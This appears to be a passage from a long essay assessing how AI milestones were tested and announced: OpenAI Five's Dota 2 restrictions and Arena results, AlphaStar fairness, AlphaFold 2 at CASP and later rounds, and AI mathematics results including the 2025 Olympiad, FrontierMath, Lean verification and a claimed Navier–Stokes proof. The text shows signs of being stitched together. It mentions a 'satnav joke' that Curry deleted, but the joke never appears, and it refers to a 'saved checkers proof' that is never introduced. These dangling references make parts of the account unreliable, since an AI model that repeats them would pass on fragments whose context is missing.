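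OpenAI began with one-on-one matches, in which each side has a single hero. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that beat the world's top professionals in these matches "under standard tournament rules". Some tournaments include one-on-one matches, and OpenAI had not simplified them. The bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest annual tournament.

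OpenAI kept improving the bot during the week of testing. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the August 10 version but beat the previous day's version 2–1. The researcher Alex Irpan later recalled that when OpenAI let people at the tournament play an older version, they found many odd tactics that beat it.

In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had learned entirely by playing against itself. OpenAI set the much harder goal of beating top professionals at The International that August, "subject only to a limited set of heroes", but said it might not succeed. At the time the program had beaten only amateurs and semi-professionals, under many other restrictions. The table shows what happened to each restriction.

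| Restriction in June 2018 | Later change |
|---|---|
| Both teams use the same five heroes | OpenAI expanded the pool to 18 heroes in July 2018, then cut it to 17 for 2019 |
| No wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map | Lifted in July 2018 |
| No fighting Roshan, a monster that guards a valuable reward | Lifted in July 2018 |
| No invisibility | Lifted in July 2018 |
| Five invulnerable couriers to carry each team's items, instead of one that enemies can kill | Lifted for The International in August 2018 |
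| No Scan, an ability that detects hidden enemies | Lifted by April 2019 |
| Several ordinary items banned | Lifted in stages by April 2019 |
| No summoned units or copies of heroes | Partly kept: the 2019 version excluded three items and a power-up that let a player control extra units |

OpenAI also slowed the program's reactions in July 2018, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It had seen no sign that this changed how the program played.

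### The lost tournament

On August 5, 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third game, for which OpenAI had asked the audience to choose the program's heroes. The audience deliberately chose badly, and the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% beforehand. It had estimated 95% after choosing its own heroes for the first game (OpenAI, 2018). These estimates came from games against itself, so they may not have been accurate against people, but they suggest that the choice of heroes mattered a great deal.

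The limited pool also made that choice easier for a computer. With n heroes available, the number of ways to fill two opposing teams of five is:

C(n, 5) × C(n − 5, 5)

There are about 11 million ways to choose two opposing teams of five from 18 heroes, few enough for OpenAI's program to evaluate every one. With 117 heroes, there are about 22 quadrillion. Limiting the pool to 18 heroes therefore removed characters and also let OpenAI handle a difficult part of the game, choosing heroes, by exhaustive calculation.

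Four days later OpenAI Five played three private games against Team Secret, a leading professional team, and lost two. It then lost both of its games at The International, the first to paiN Gaming, which was already out of the tournament, and the second to a group of Chinese stars. The program again did not choose its own heroes. The Register (2018) reported that OpenAI and the human team agreed on balanced line-ups, while WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI save humanity* said a third party drew them up.

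OpenAI had missed its goal, and OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* reported both losses plainly. "We're not really shocked," team member Filip Wolski told The Register. The program faced stronger opponents, new courier rules and fixed line-ups all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The team had also been adjusting the training settings by hand in the last few days, hoping for a sudden improvement. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) later listed this episode among the project's "bloopers".

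### The world champions

OpenAI kept training the program for another eight months. On April 13, 2019, the program beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, 2–0 in a public match. OpenAI (2019) called it the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game and, in the same announcement, retired OpenAI Five as a competitor.

OG held the title but was not necessarily the strongest team that spring. Irpan noted that one ranking site placed it 11th, though he thought OpenAI Five could have beaten the higher-ranked teams too with enough training. Two games are also very little evidence, since a team exactly as good as OG would win both games a quarter of the time.

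OpenAI's private matches strengthen the case. Berner and colleagues list ten games against three professional teams between October 2018 and February 2019, and OpenAI Five won all of them. With the two games against OG, that makes twelve wins in a row, which an evenly matched team would manage once in 4,096 attempts. Some of these games did not fully test the final rules, because they used fixed line-ups or gave both teams the same heroes. But the list also includes the losses to Team Secret, so OpenAI published private losses as well as wins.

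Twelve games against four teams could not show whether professionals would learn to beat the program. After the match, OG player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said his team would surely win at least one game out of five. Over 50 games, he thought, it would start winning "very very reliably". OpenAI retired the program, so OG never had a public chance to show this.

The restriction to 17 heroes reflected a real limit of the system. OpenAI had spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25, but with the new heroes the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match. Berner and colleagues are more optimistic about larger pools, because in their experiments training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They concede that these experiments covered only the early part of training, and the failure with 25 heroes suggests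 that the later part would be harder.

### Four days in the Arena

OpenAI let the public try to break its program, which IBM and DeepMind had not done with their champions. From April 18 to 21, 2019, anyone could sign up to play OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to learn to what extent people could exploit the program or reliably beat it. One team member told GamesBeat that this had been a "massive shift" from the team's competitive mindset.

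The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, so its win rate was:

7,215 / (7,215 + 42) = 7,215 / 7,257 ≈ 99.4%

In 3,140 of these wins, the human team had abandoned the game. Berner and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, explaining that people often quit when they were losing, or even right after the choice of heroes. Counting only finished games gives:

(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

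The 99.4% win rate is probably a little too high, because a few people may have left games they could have won for technical or personal reasons. The 99.0% rate is probably a little too low, because most of the people who quit would have lost. The two win rates are close, but the share of games lost rises from 0.6% to 1.0%.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, but Berner and colleagues write in one place that it defeated "99.4% of human players", and DeepMind's StarCraft paper uses a similar phrase. The share of teams is different because many teams played more than once. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least one game, so OpenAI Five was unbeaten against 99.1% of teams.

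The 42 losses were spread unevenly. Canaan and colleagues note that one team won ten games in a row, which leaves at most 32 wins for the other 28 successful teams. If that team had only the average 1% chance of winning each game, a streak of ten would be practically impossible. Even with a 50% chance in each game, a team would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all of a given ten games. So these players had almost certainly found an approach that worked repeatedly.

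The totals alone do not show what that approach was, but observers had suggested some likely weaknesses. N0tail thought the program had flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. Mike Cook, an AI researcher whom Canaan and colleagues cite, had warned in 2018 that the program might be confused by unusual line-ups or tricks it had never met in games against itself. He also thought its skill in team fights could make it look better at the whole game than it was.

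The Arena was a harder test than the anonymous StarCraft games in one respect, because people knew they were playing a program and could come back with a new plan. But they had only four days, and most were much weaker than OG.

### Which contest was fairer?

The table compares the main tests.

| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the game | One pairing of races, one map | All three races, four maps | 17 of 117 heroes, a few items excluded |
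| View | All visible units at once | Camera | All visible units at once |
| Speed | Combat bursts of about 500 APM or more | At most 22 actions in five seconds | At most 7.5 actions a second for each hero |
| Average reaction delay | 350 ms | 110 ms, plus waits averaging 370 ms between looks | 217 ms |
| Human opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players online | The reigning world champions |

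Both developers announced that their system was the first of its kind, and both claims can be true because each developer chose criteria that fit its own strengths. OpenAI emphasized the opponent and pointed out that AlphaStar had lost its live match. DeepMind emphasized that its system played without game restrictions, and Vinyals and colleagues list OpenAI Five's simplified rules, limited heroes and lack of a camera.

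Canaan and colleagues separate input fairness, whether both sides receive the same information, from output fairness, whether they can act in the same ways. By October AlphaStar had come fairly close to people on both, but OpenAI Five had not. It instantly received the health and items of every visible hero, while a person has to click on each hero to check them. Its five networks were identical copies that received almost the same information. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that compared OpenAI Five to a team "with programmable mice and telepathy" and noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using such mice.

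The program's reaction delay was also less human than it appears. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the program took five to eight frames to respond, or 217 milliseconds on average. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to what they see in a laboratory test, but there they are waiting for one simple signal, while a Dota player has to notice one event among ten heroes and dozens of other units. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react more slowly during a game. Cook saw the program interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, even with the 200-millisecond delay.

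A rule that applies to both sides can also favor one of them. Both OG and OpenAI Five could use only the same 17 heroes, but OG's players had spent their careers playing with the full pool, so much of what they knew was useless in this match. OpenAI Five had practiced almost entirely on the restricted game, for the equivalent of 45,000 years. People also had an advantage, because they could understand a new situation without having played it thousands of times. N0tail expected to learn a great deal from just 50 games.

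The developers had practical reasons for these choices. DeepMind said it started with one race to save training time and get less variable results from its league. OpenAI left out items that create extra units because controlling them would have complicated the system. It also wrote fixed rules for buying items and controlling the courier, and saw no need to replace them once the program was winning. Both programs received data instead of a picture of the screen. OpenAI said that drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computation required, and that it wanted to study planning rather than visual processing.

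Canaan and colleagues find this last argument persuasive. If a program had to play from the screen exactly as a person does, no result in video games would count until researchers had essentially solved computer vision. They also cite the commentator Haomiao Huang, who thought AlphaStar should use its superhuman speed because a system for real-world problems ought to use whatever advantages it has.

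These are good reasons to run a restricted experiment, but weaker reasons to leave the restrictions out of the headline. The limit of 17 heroes hardly matters if OpenAI's claim is that very large-scale self-play can produce skillful teamwork in a complicated game, but it matters a lot if the claim is that a machine beat the world champions at Dota 2, because professionals would not recognize a game missing 100 heroes as the one they compete in. Canaan and colleagues observe that researchers usually follow a first success with versions that need fewer special conditions. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar within a year, but OpenAI retired its program as a competitor while the hero limit was still in place.

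## Entering an outside blind test: protein structure

DeepMind chose the opponents for AlphaGo's matches and helped set the limits on AlphaStar. For protein structure, it instead entered a contest that biologists had been running since 1994.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take years. In 1972, when accepting a Nobel Prize, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape. If so, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence alone. Researchers spent the next five decades trying to predict protein shapes this way.

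### How CASP works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years. It is a blind test, so entrants do not know the correct answers when they submit. Laboratories tell the organizers about proteins whose structures they are about to determine, or have determined but not yet published, and the organizers release the amino acid sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, and CASP publishes all the predictions and analyses. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organizers' overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

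The current rules protect both the answers and the judging. In its call for targets, CASP requires laboratories that supply proteins to keep the data out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the predictions are in. CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge and tells entrants not to contact assessors directly.

At CASP, DeepMind decided only whether to enter and how to describe the result. It did not choose the proteins, deadline, scoring or judges, and a poor result would have been public. By contrast, IBM and Kasparov had to negotiate the terms of their match, and DeepMind decided when to end AlphaStar's test rounds.

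Some of the contest's advisers come from teams that have entered it. In 2026 its scientific advisory board included John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, and David Baker, who runs a leading competing laboratory. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it matters less when the correct answers come from an experiment.

An episode from 2020 shows why CASP needs experimentally determined structures to judge predictions reliably. The CASP community predicted structures for ten coronavirus proteins that nobody had yet determined, then used dozens of methods to estimate which predictions were best. The methods disagreed widely. When experimenters later determined two of the structures, DeepMind's predictions were by far the most accurate, but only one method had picked a DeepMind prediction as the best, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that consensus-based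 methods rejected DeepMind's predictions because they were so much better than the rest.

### GDT_TS and the mark of 90

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, is from its true position. It uses one carbon atom in each residue's backbone, so the score does not directly measure the side chains that stick out from it. Distances are in ångströms (Å), where one ångström is a tenth of a nanometer. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their true positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å, then:

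GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

For example, if 75% of residues are within 1 Å, 92% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (75 + 92 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 91.25.

Biologists often use another measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared distance. A few large errors can dominate it. Suppose 95 of a protein's 100 residues are 0.5 Å out of place, and a loose tail of five residues is 10 Å out of place. The GDT_TS is 95, but the RMSD is about 2.3 Å, which makes a mostly excellent prediction look mediocre.

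CASP had no official pass mark. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), cites John Moult, who co-founded and chairs CASP, for the view that a score of around 90 is "informally considered" competitive with experiment. The number came from earlier rounds, where even the best predictions for the easiest proteins leveled off at about 90, although entrants could adapt the known structure of a close relative. Experiments contain errors too, so the organizers took 90 as roughly the best agreement anyone could expect. The mark was informal because it estimated a typical limit, while the accuracy of experiments varies from protein to protein.

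The estimate was somewhat low. In 2020 the best predictions for the easiest proteins scored about 95, so the older methods must have caused part of the apparent ceiling.

Other thresholds would have given other completion dates. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that, by this classical standard, entrants had already solved the problem for most proteins in 2018. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi placed experimental accuracy above 95, a level that fewer than half of DeepMind's 2020 predictions reached.

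### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

DeepMind's first AlphaFold was the most accurate entrant in 2018. For the 14th round, CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind built a new system, AlphaFold 2.

To predict a protein's shape from its sequence, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together over the course of evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network repeatedly refines its estimates of how the positions relate to one another, then produces coordinates for the atoms and an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

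AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87.0 in the hardest category, proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure. About two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90. Other groups did better on only four of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins that the assessors scored.

DeepMind also reported an average error of about 1.6 Å, roughly the width of an atom. AlQuraishi's breakdown suggests that this is the median error for the backbone. The median for all atoms, including side chains, was 2.1 Å. DeepMind's chart of progress in the hardest category uses the best of the five predictions each team submitted for a protein. This slightly overstates how accurate every team's predictions would be in practice, because a biologist who didn't know the true structure would not know which of the five to use.

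AlQuraishi had worried that the proteins might have been unusually easy that year, but the organizers found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. On some proteins, even the second-best method scored around 20, about what a random guess would get, while AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90.

The best evidence of accuracy came from experimental work and was independent of the mark of 90. X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and researchers can often supply the rest with a good enough approximate model. They used CASP14 predictions this way to solve three difficult structures, including one that the laboratory of Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, had been unable to solve for close to a decade. A prediction also helped correct a mistake in one of the experimental structures. For another protein, the best predictions fit the raw laboratory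 measurements better than the official structure did.

### Three wordings of one result

DeepMind titled its November 30, 2020 announcement "AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". It attributed this judgment to the CASP organizers and described the problem as figuring out what shapes proteins fold into. Near the end, it listed open questions, such as how several proteins fit together, how they interact with DNA and drugs, and exactly where every side chain goes.

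CASP's organizers issued their own press release the same day, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). The headline is just as broad, but in the text they credit AlphaFold only with determining the shape of "many" proteins. One organizer, Andriy Kryshtafovych, described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". According to a footnote, the test proteins did not include complexes, groups of proteins that work together.

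In their scientific paper the following year, the organizers concluded that the problem was "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins", putting in the main claim a restriction that had previously been in a footnote. An ordered protein settles into a stable shape, which some proteins, and parts of many others, never do.

The test's organizers independently called DeepMind's result a solution, which gave DeepMind outside support that IBM and OpenAI lacked when they announced their victories. But that support covered less than DeepMind's headline suggested.

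### What counts as the folding problem

AlQuraishi complained that people use "protein folding" for several different problems. One is predicting the final shape of a single protein, which AlphaFold 2 did. Others are predicting how several chains form a complex and which shapes a flexible protein can move between. Explaining how a chain folds is a separate problem, since a program can predict the right final shape without showing the steps that lead to it. Biologists also want to know what happens when a mutation changes the sequence.

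Many objections to "solved" concerned these other problems. ZME Science (2020) reported that Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at the California Institute of Technology, considered AlphaFold 2 an important step but thought protein folding was far from solved. Michael Thompson, a structural biologist at the University of California, objected that a big step forward was not the same as solving "a decades-old problem in biology and chemical physics". He also noted that DeepMind had published neither a paper nor its code.

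Some critics thought a real solution should work from a single sequence, because a protein folds without information about its evolutionary relatives. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that, for the hardest proteins in CASP14, accuracy did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. In a larger test, DeepMind found that accuracy did fall when there were fewer than about 30, although some predictions from only one sequence were still very accurate. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose coding agents still depend on stored data, predicting structures reasonably well with access to databases but much worse without them.

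Others wanted the solution to include the folding process. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal had argued that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by random search, so it must follow a specific path. The organizers call this argument fallacious, because a chain loses energy as it folds, which guides it toward the final shape. They add that scientists have designed many working proteins without designing a folding path. This is a good reply to the view that prediction requires knowing the path, but it does not explain how real chains fold. AlQuraishi, who accepted the word "solution" for structure prediction, wrote that understanding the folding process could take another five, ten or a hundred years.

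### How accurate is accurate enough?

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected to the claim even for single proteins. He wrote that only two-thirds of the predictions were comparable to experiment, and that DeepMind could not have known which ones until it saw the experimental structures. He also argued that drug designers need atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å, but AlphaFold 2's best prediction had an error of 0.9 Å across all atoms.

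Curry deleted the satnav joke on December 12. He maintained that his statement had been strictly true but said it missed the more important point that the score broadly reflects how close a prediction is to the real structure. A prediction that scores 88 is slightly less accurate than one that scores 91, whereas a failed satnav sends the driver to the wrong place. He also recommended AlQuraishi's assessment, which was more favorable than his own.

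The organizers' later analysis weakens the other half of his objection. AlphaFold 2 estimated its own errors well, with an average accuracy of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so users could often tell which parts of a prediction to trust. The CASP14 results did not address his point about drugs.

The crystallographer John Helliwell, in *DeepMind and CASP14*, distinguished a protein's fold, which is the path of its backbone, from its full structure, which includes the position of every atom and determines what the protein does. He noted that about a third of proteins contain metals, and that predicting which metal binds where remained unsolved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 had accurately modeled the parts of three proteins that hold zinc or heme, an iron-containing molecule, even though its predictions left out the zinc and heme. So it could model a binding site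 accurately, but a biologist would still have to find out what binds there.

AlQuraishi defended DeepMind's claim even though AlphaFold 2 had made parts of his own research obsolete. He based his defense on the difference between scientific problems, where nobody knows a route to the answer, and engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned almost all of structure prediction, including complexes, into engineering, with the possible exception of proteins that change shape. He admitted that some of this engineering might take more effort than everything before it.

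He was much less happy with how DeepMind presented its method, and said its conference talk contained almost no detail. DeepMind published a full paper and released extensive code the following year. Outsiders could then run AlphaFold 2 on proteins they chose, but they never had similar access to AlphaGo or Deep Blue.

### What later rounds closed

The claim has held up for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because most predictions already agreed with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. In slides for the 2024 round, published by CASP, an assessor wrote that the single-protein problem "is still 'solved'" and that entrants had missed no folds. Most of the remaining low scores came from proteins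 with 500 or more residues.

According to the same slides, current methods are not sensitive to mutations. A program may predict the normal shape for a protein that a mutation has damaged, so an accurate prediction of the healthy protein does not explain what goes wrong in a disease.

Predictions of protein complexes improved quickly after DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 on complexes and released the result. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, report that entrants produced at least one successful prediction for 31% of complexes in 2020 and 90% in 2022. Success required only a score above 0.5 on four measures that run from 0 to 1. In the 2024 round, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues call the problem "an unsolved challenge". In the main part of the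 test, the organizers also told entrants how many copies of each protein the complex contained, information a biologist may not have.

Antibodies bound to their targets have been especially difficult to predict. An antibody and a virus protein have no long shared evolutionary history, so their sequences lack the clues that AlphaFold uses to predict which parts touch. In 2024 one group succeeded on more than 60% of these complexes by using an older, physics-based method to test a very large number of ways to fit the proteins together. There were only eight, too few to establish a breakthrough. AlQuraishi's prediction that complexes had become an engineering problem looks right for many of them, but the best progress on antibodies came from an approach other than AlphaFold's.

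In 2024 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which could also predict structures involving DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind did not enter that year's CASP, but an outside researcher submitted predictions from AlphaFold 3's public server. Overall, they were only modestly better than AlphaFold 2's. The organizers also ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison on small molecules bound to proteins, and it beat every entrant. But the results in this category often fell short of experimental accuracy, even though the targets were fairly easy, so part of Curry's objection about drug design still applied four years later.

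Predictions for RNA were worse. Almost all were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and AI methods did no better than traditional ones. The likely reason is that the public archive contains far fewer RNA structures to train on. Predictions for molecules that change shape were partly successful. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that some groups produced reasonably accurate models of both shapes for five of the ten systems. CASP scores structures rather than the steps that lead to them, so none of these results settles how a chain folds.

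Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, the part of the problem that CASP had tested. The prize is strong evidence that scientists outside DeepMind consider the work important, but it doesn't show how well AlphaFold handles complexes or mutations. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that the AlphaFold team had broken up. Unlike AlphaGo's retirement, this did not end the testing, because other groups can still run AlphaFold and CASP continues without DeepMind.

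For the 2026 round, the organizers looked for problems that AI methods had not solved. They told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. They also made antibodies and related immune complexes a separate category. Removing many of the easy cases keeps the test useful, but average scores may fall even if the methods improve.

The results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The report relies on information from the supercomputing center and gives rankings without accuracy scores. A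 team can come first in a category where every entrant did badly, so the ranking alone does not show whether anyone has solved structure prediction for immune complexes.

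## Proof checkers, official graders and expert committees: mathematics

CASP's assessors can compare a predicted protein with a laboratory measurement, but judging a mathematical proof means deciding whether each step follows from the ones before it and whether the theorem at the end is the one people wanted. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers obtained these judgments from contest graders, a private benchmark, proof-checking software and a committee of experts.

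### Contest graders: the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which pre-university students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two 4.5-hour sessions. On July 19, 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had earned a gold-medal score. Wei called this "a longstanding grand challenge in AI", as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

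By OpenAI's account, the model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems and received the same score. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that Google DeepMind's entry the year before had scored 28.

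The IMO graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. OpenAI hired three former medalists, who graded each of its proofs independently and then had to agree on the score. It also posted the proofs online for any mathematician to check.

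Scientific American reported that 35 was the lowest score that earned gold that year, so a one-point deduction for a gap in an argument would have given the model silver. Twenty-six of the 630 students scored above 35.

According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, the IMO had approached OpenAI months earlier about a competition in formal mathematics, but OpenAI declined because it was focusing on natural-language systems. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company did not know that the IMO was also running an informal test with Google. Because OpenAI ran its own test, it could have kept a poor score private.

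Accounts of the timing conflict differ. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* relays a claim that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony, to leave the attention on the students. Brown said that one organizer had asked OpenAI to wait only until the ceremony ended, and that it did so. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025), an IMO coordinator disputed this and said OpenAI had announced too early. Google DeepMind then moved its own announcement forward, while Harmonic, another AI company, kept to July 28. Official grading takes time, so a developer that recruits its own graders can announce first, as OpenAI did by two days.

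### A private benchmark: FrontierMath

Six problems are a small sample of mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, has more than 300 problems in tiers of difficulty, with the hardest in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps the problems private so that models cannot learn the answers during training.

However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had seen most of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI received in return all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest.

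Comparing results on shared and held-out problems is one way to check whether OpenAI's model had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had seen (7 of 28) and 55% of those it had not (11 of 20). If the model had learned the shared solutions, it should have done better on the shared problems. It did so in Tiers 1–3, where it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and one group of problems may be harder than the other.

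The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and also uses the word "saturates".

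Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The corrections raised the Tier 4 score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by about ten points, to 88%, so they can explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. But the audit exposed a disadvantage of private benchmarks. Outside mathematicians cannot check the answer key, whereas anyone can check an Olympiad problem after the contest.

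OpenAI's access cannot explain much of the final score either. Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems left in Tier 4, so it missed about one. If Epoch AI still held out a similar share of the problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of the held-out problems too.

A saturated benchmark can no longer show which of two strong models is better. Saturation does not prove that the models can solve every mathematical problem, because every FrontierMath problem already had a known answer. Open problems have no answer key, so a developer that claims to have solved one has to persuade people that its proof is correct.

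### A proof checker: what Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that a proof's conclusion follows, step by step, from the definitions and a few basic axioms. A Lean proof includes every step, unlike the saved checkers proof.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

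People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version used subtraction that stops at zero. A formula meant to test whether two primes add up to 20 then accepts 3 and 3, because (3 + 3) − 20 gives 0. The misstated theorem passed all six kernel checks. The pair 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, the number 6.

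Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, Xena counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

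In principle anyone can run the check, but some proofs are too large for an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much the exact statement can matter. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

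∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force, such as a propeller's push. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a blowup).

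In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman, a Princeton mathematician, wrote the official description, which lists four statements. A proof of any one settles the problem. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, a smooth flow can break down in those two settings, possibly under a smooth outside force.

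OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. In the solution, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. A vortex then spirals inward, shrinks and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

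The force has to be smooth because otherwise a mathematician could cause the blowup by choosing a force that itself becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes earlier work that did not meet this requirement. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, produced a blowup by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

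OpenAI therefore met the official criterion. But its proof did not show that statement A was false, because A concerns fluids with no outside force. It remained possible that a fluid blows up only when an outside force pushes it in exactly the right way.

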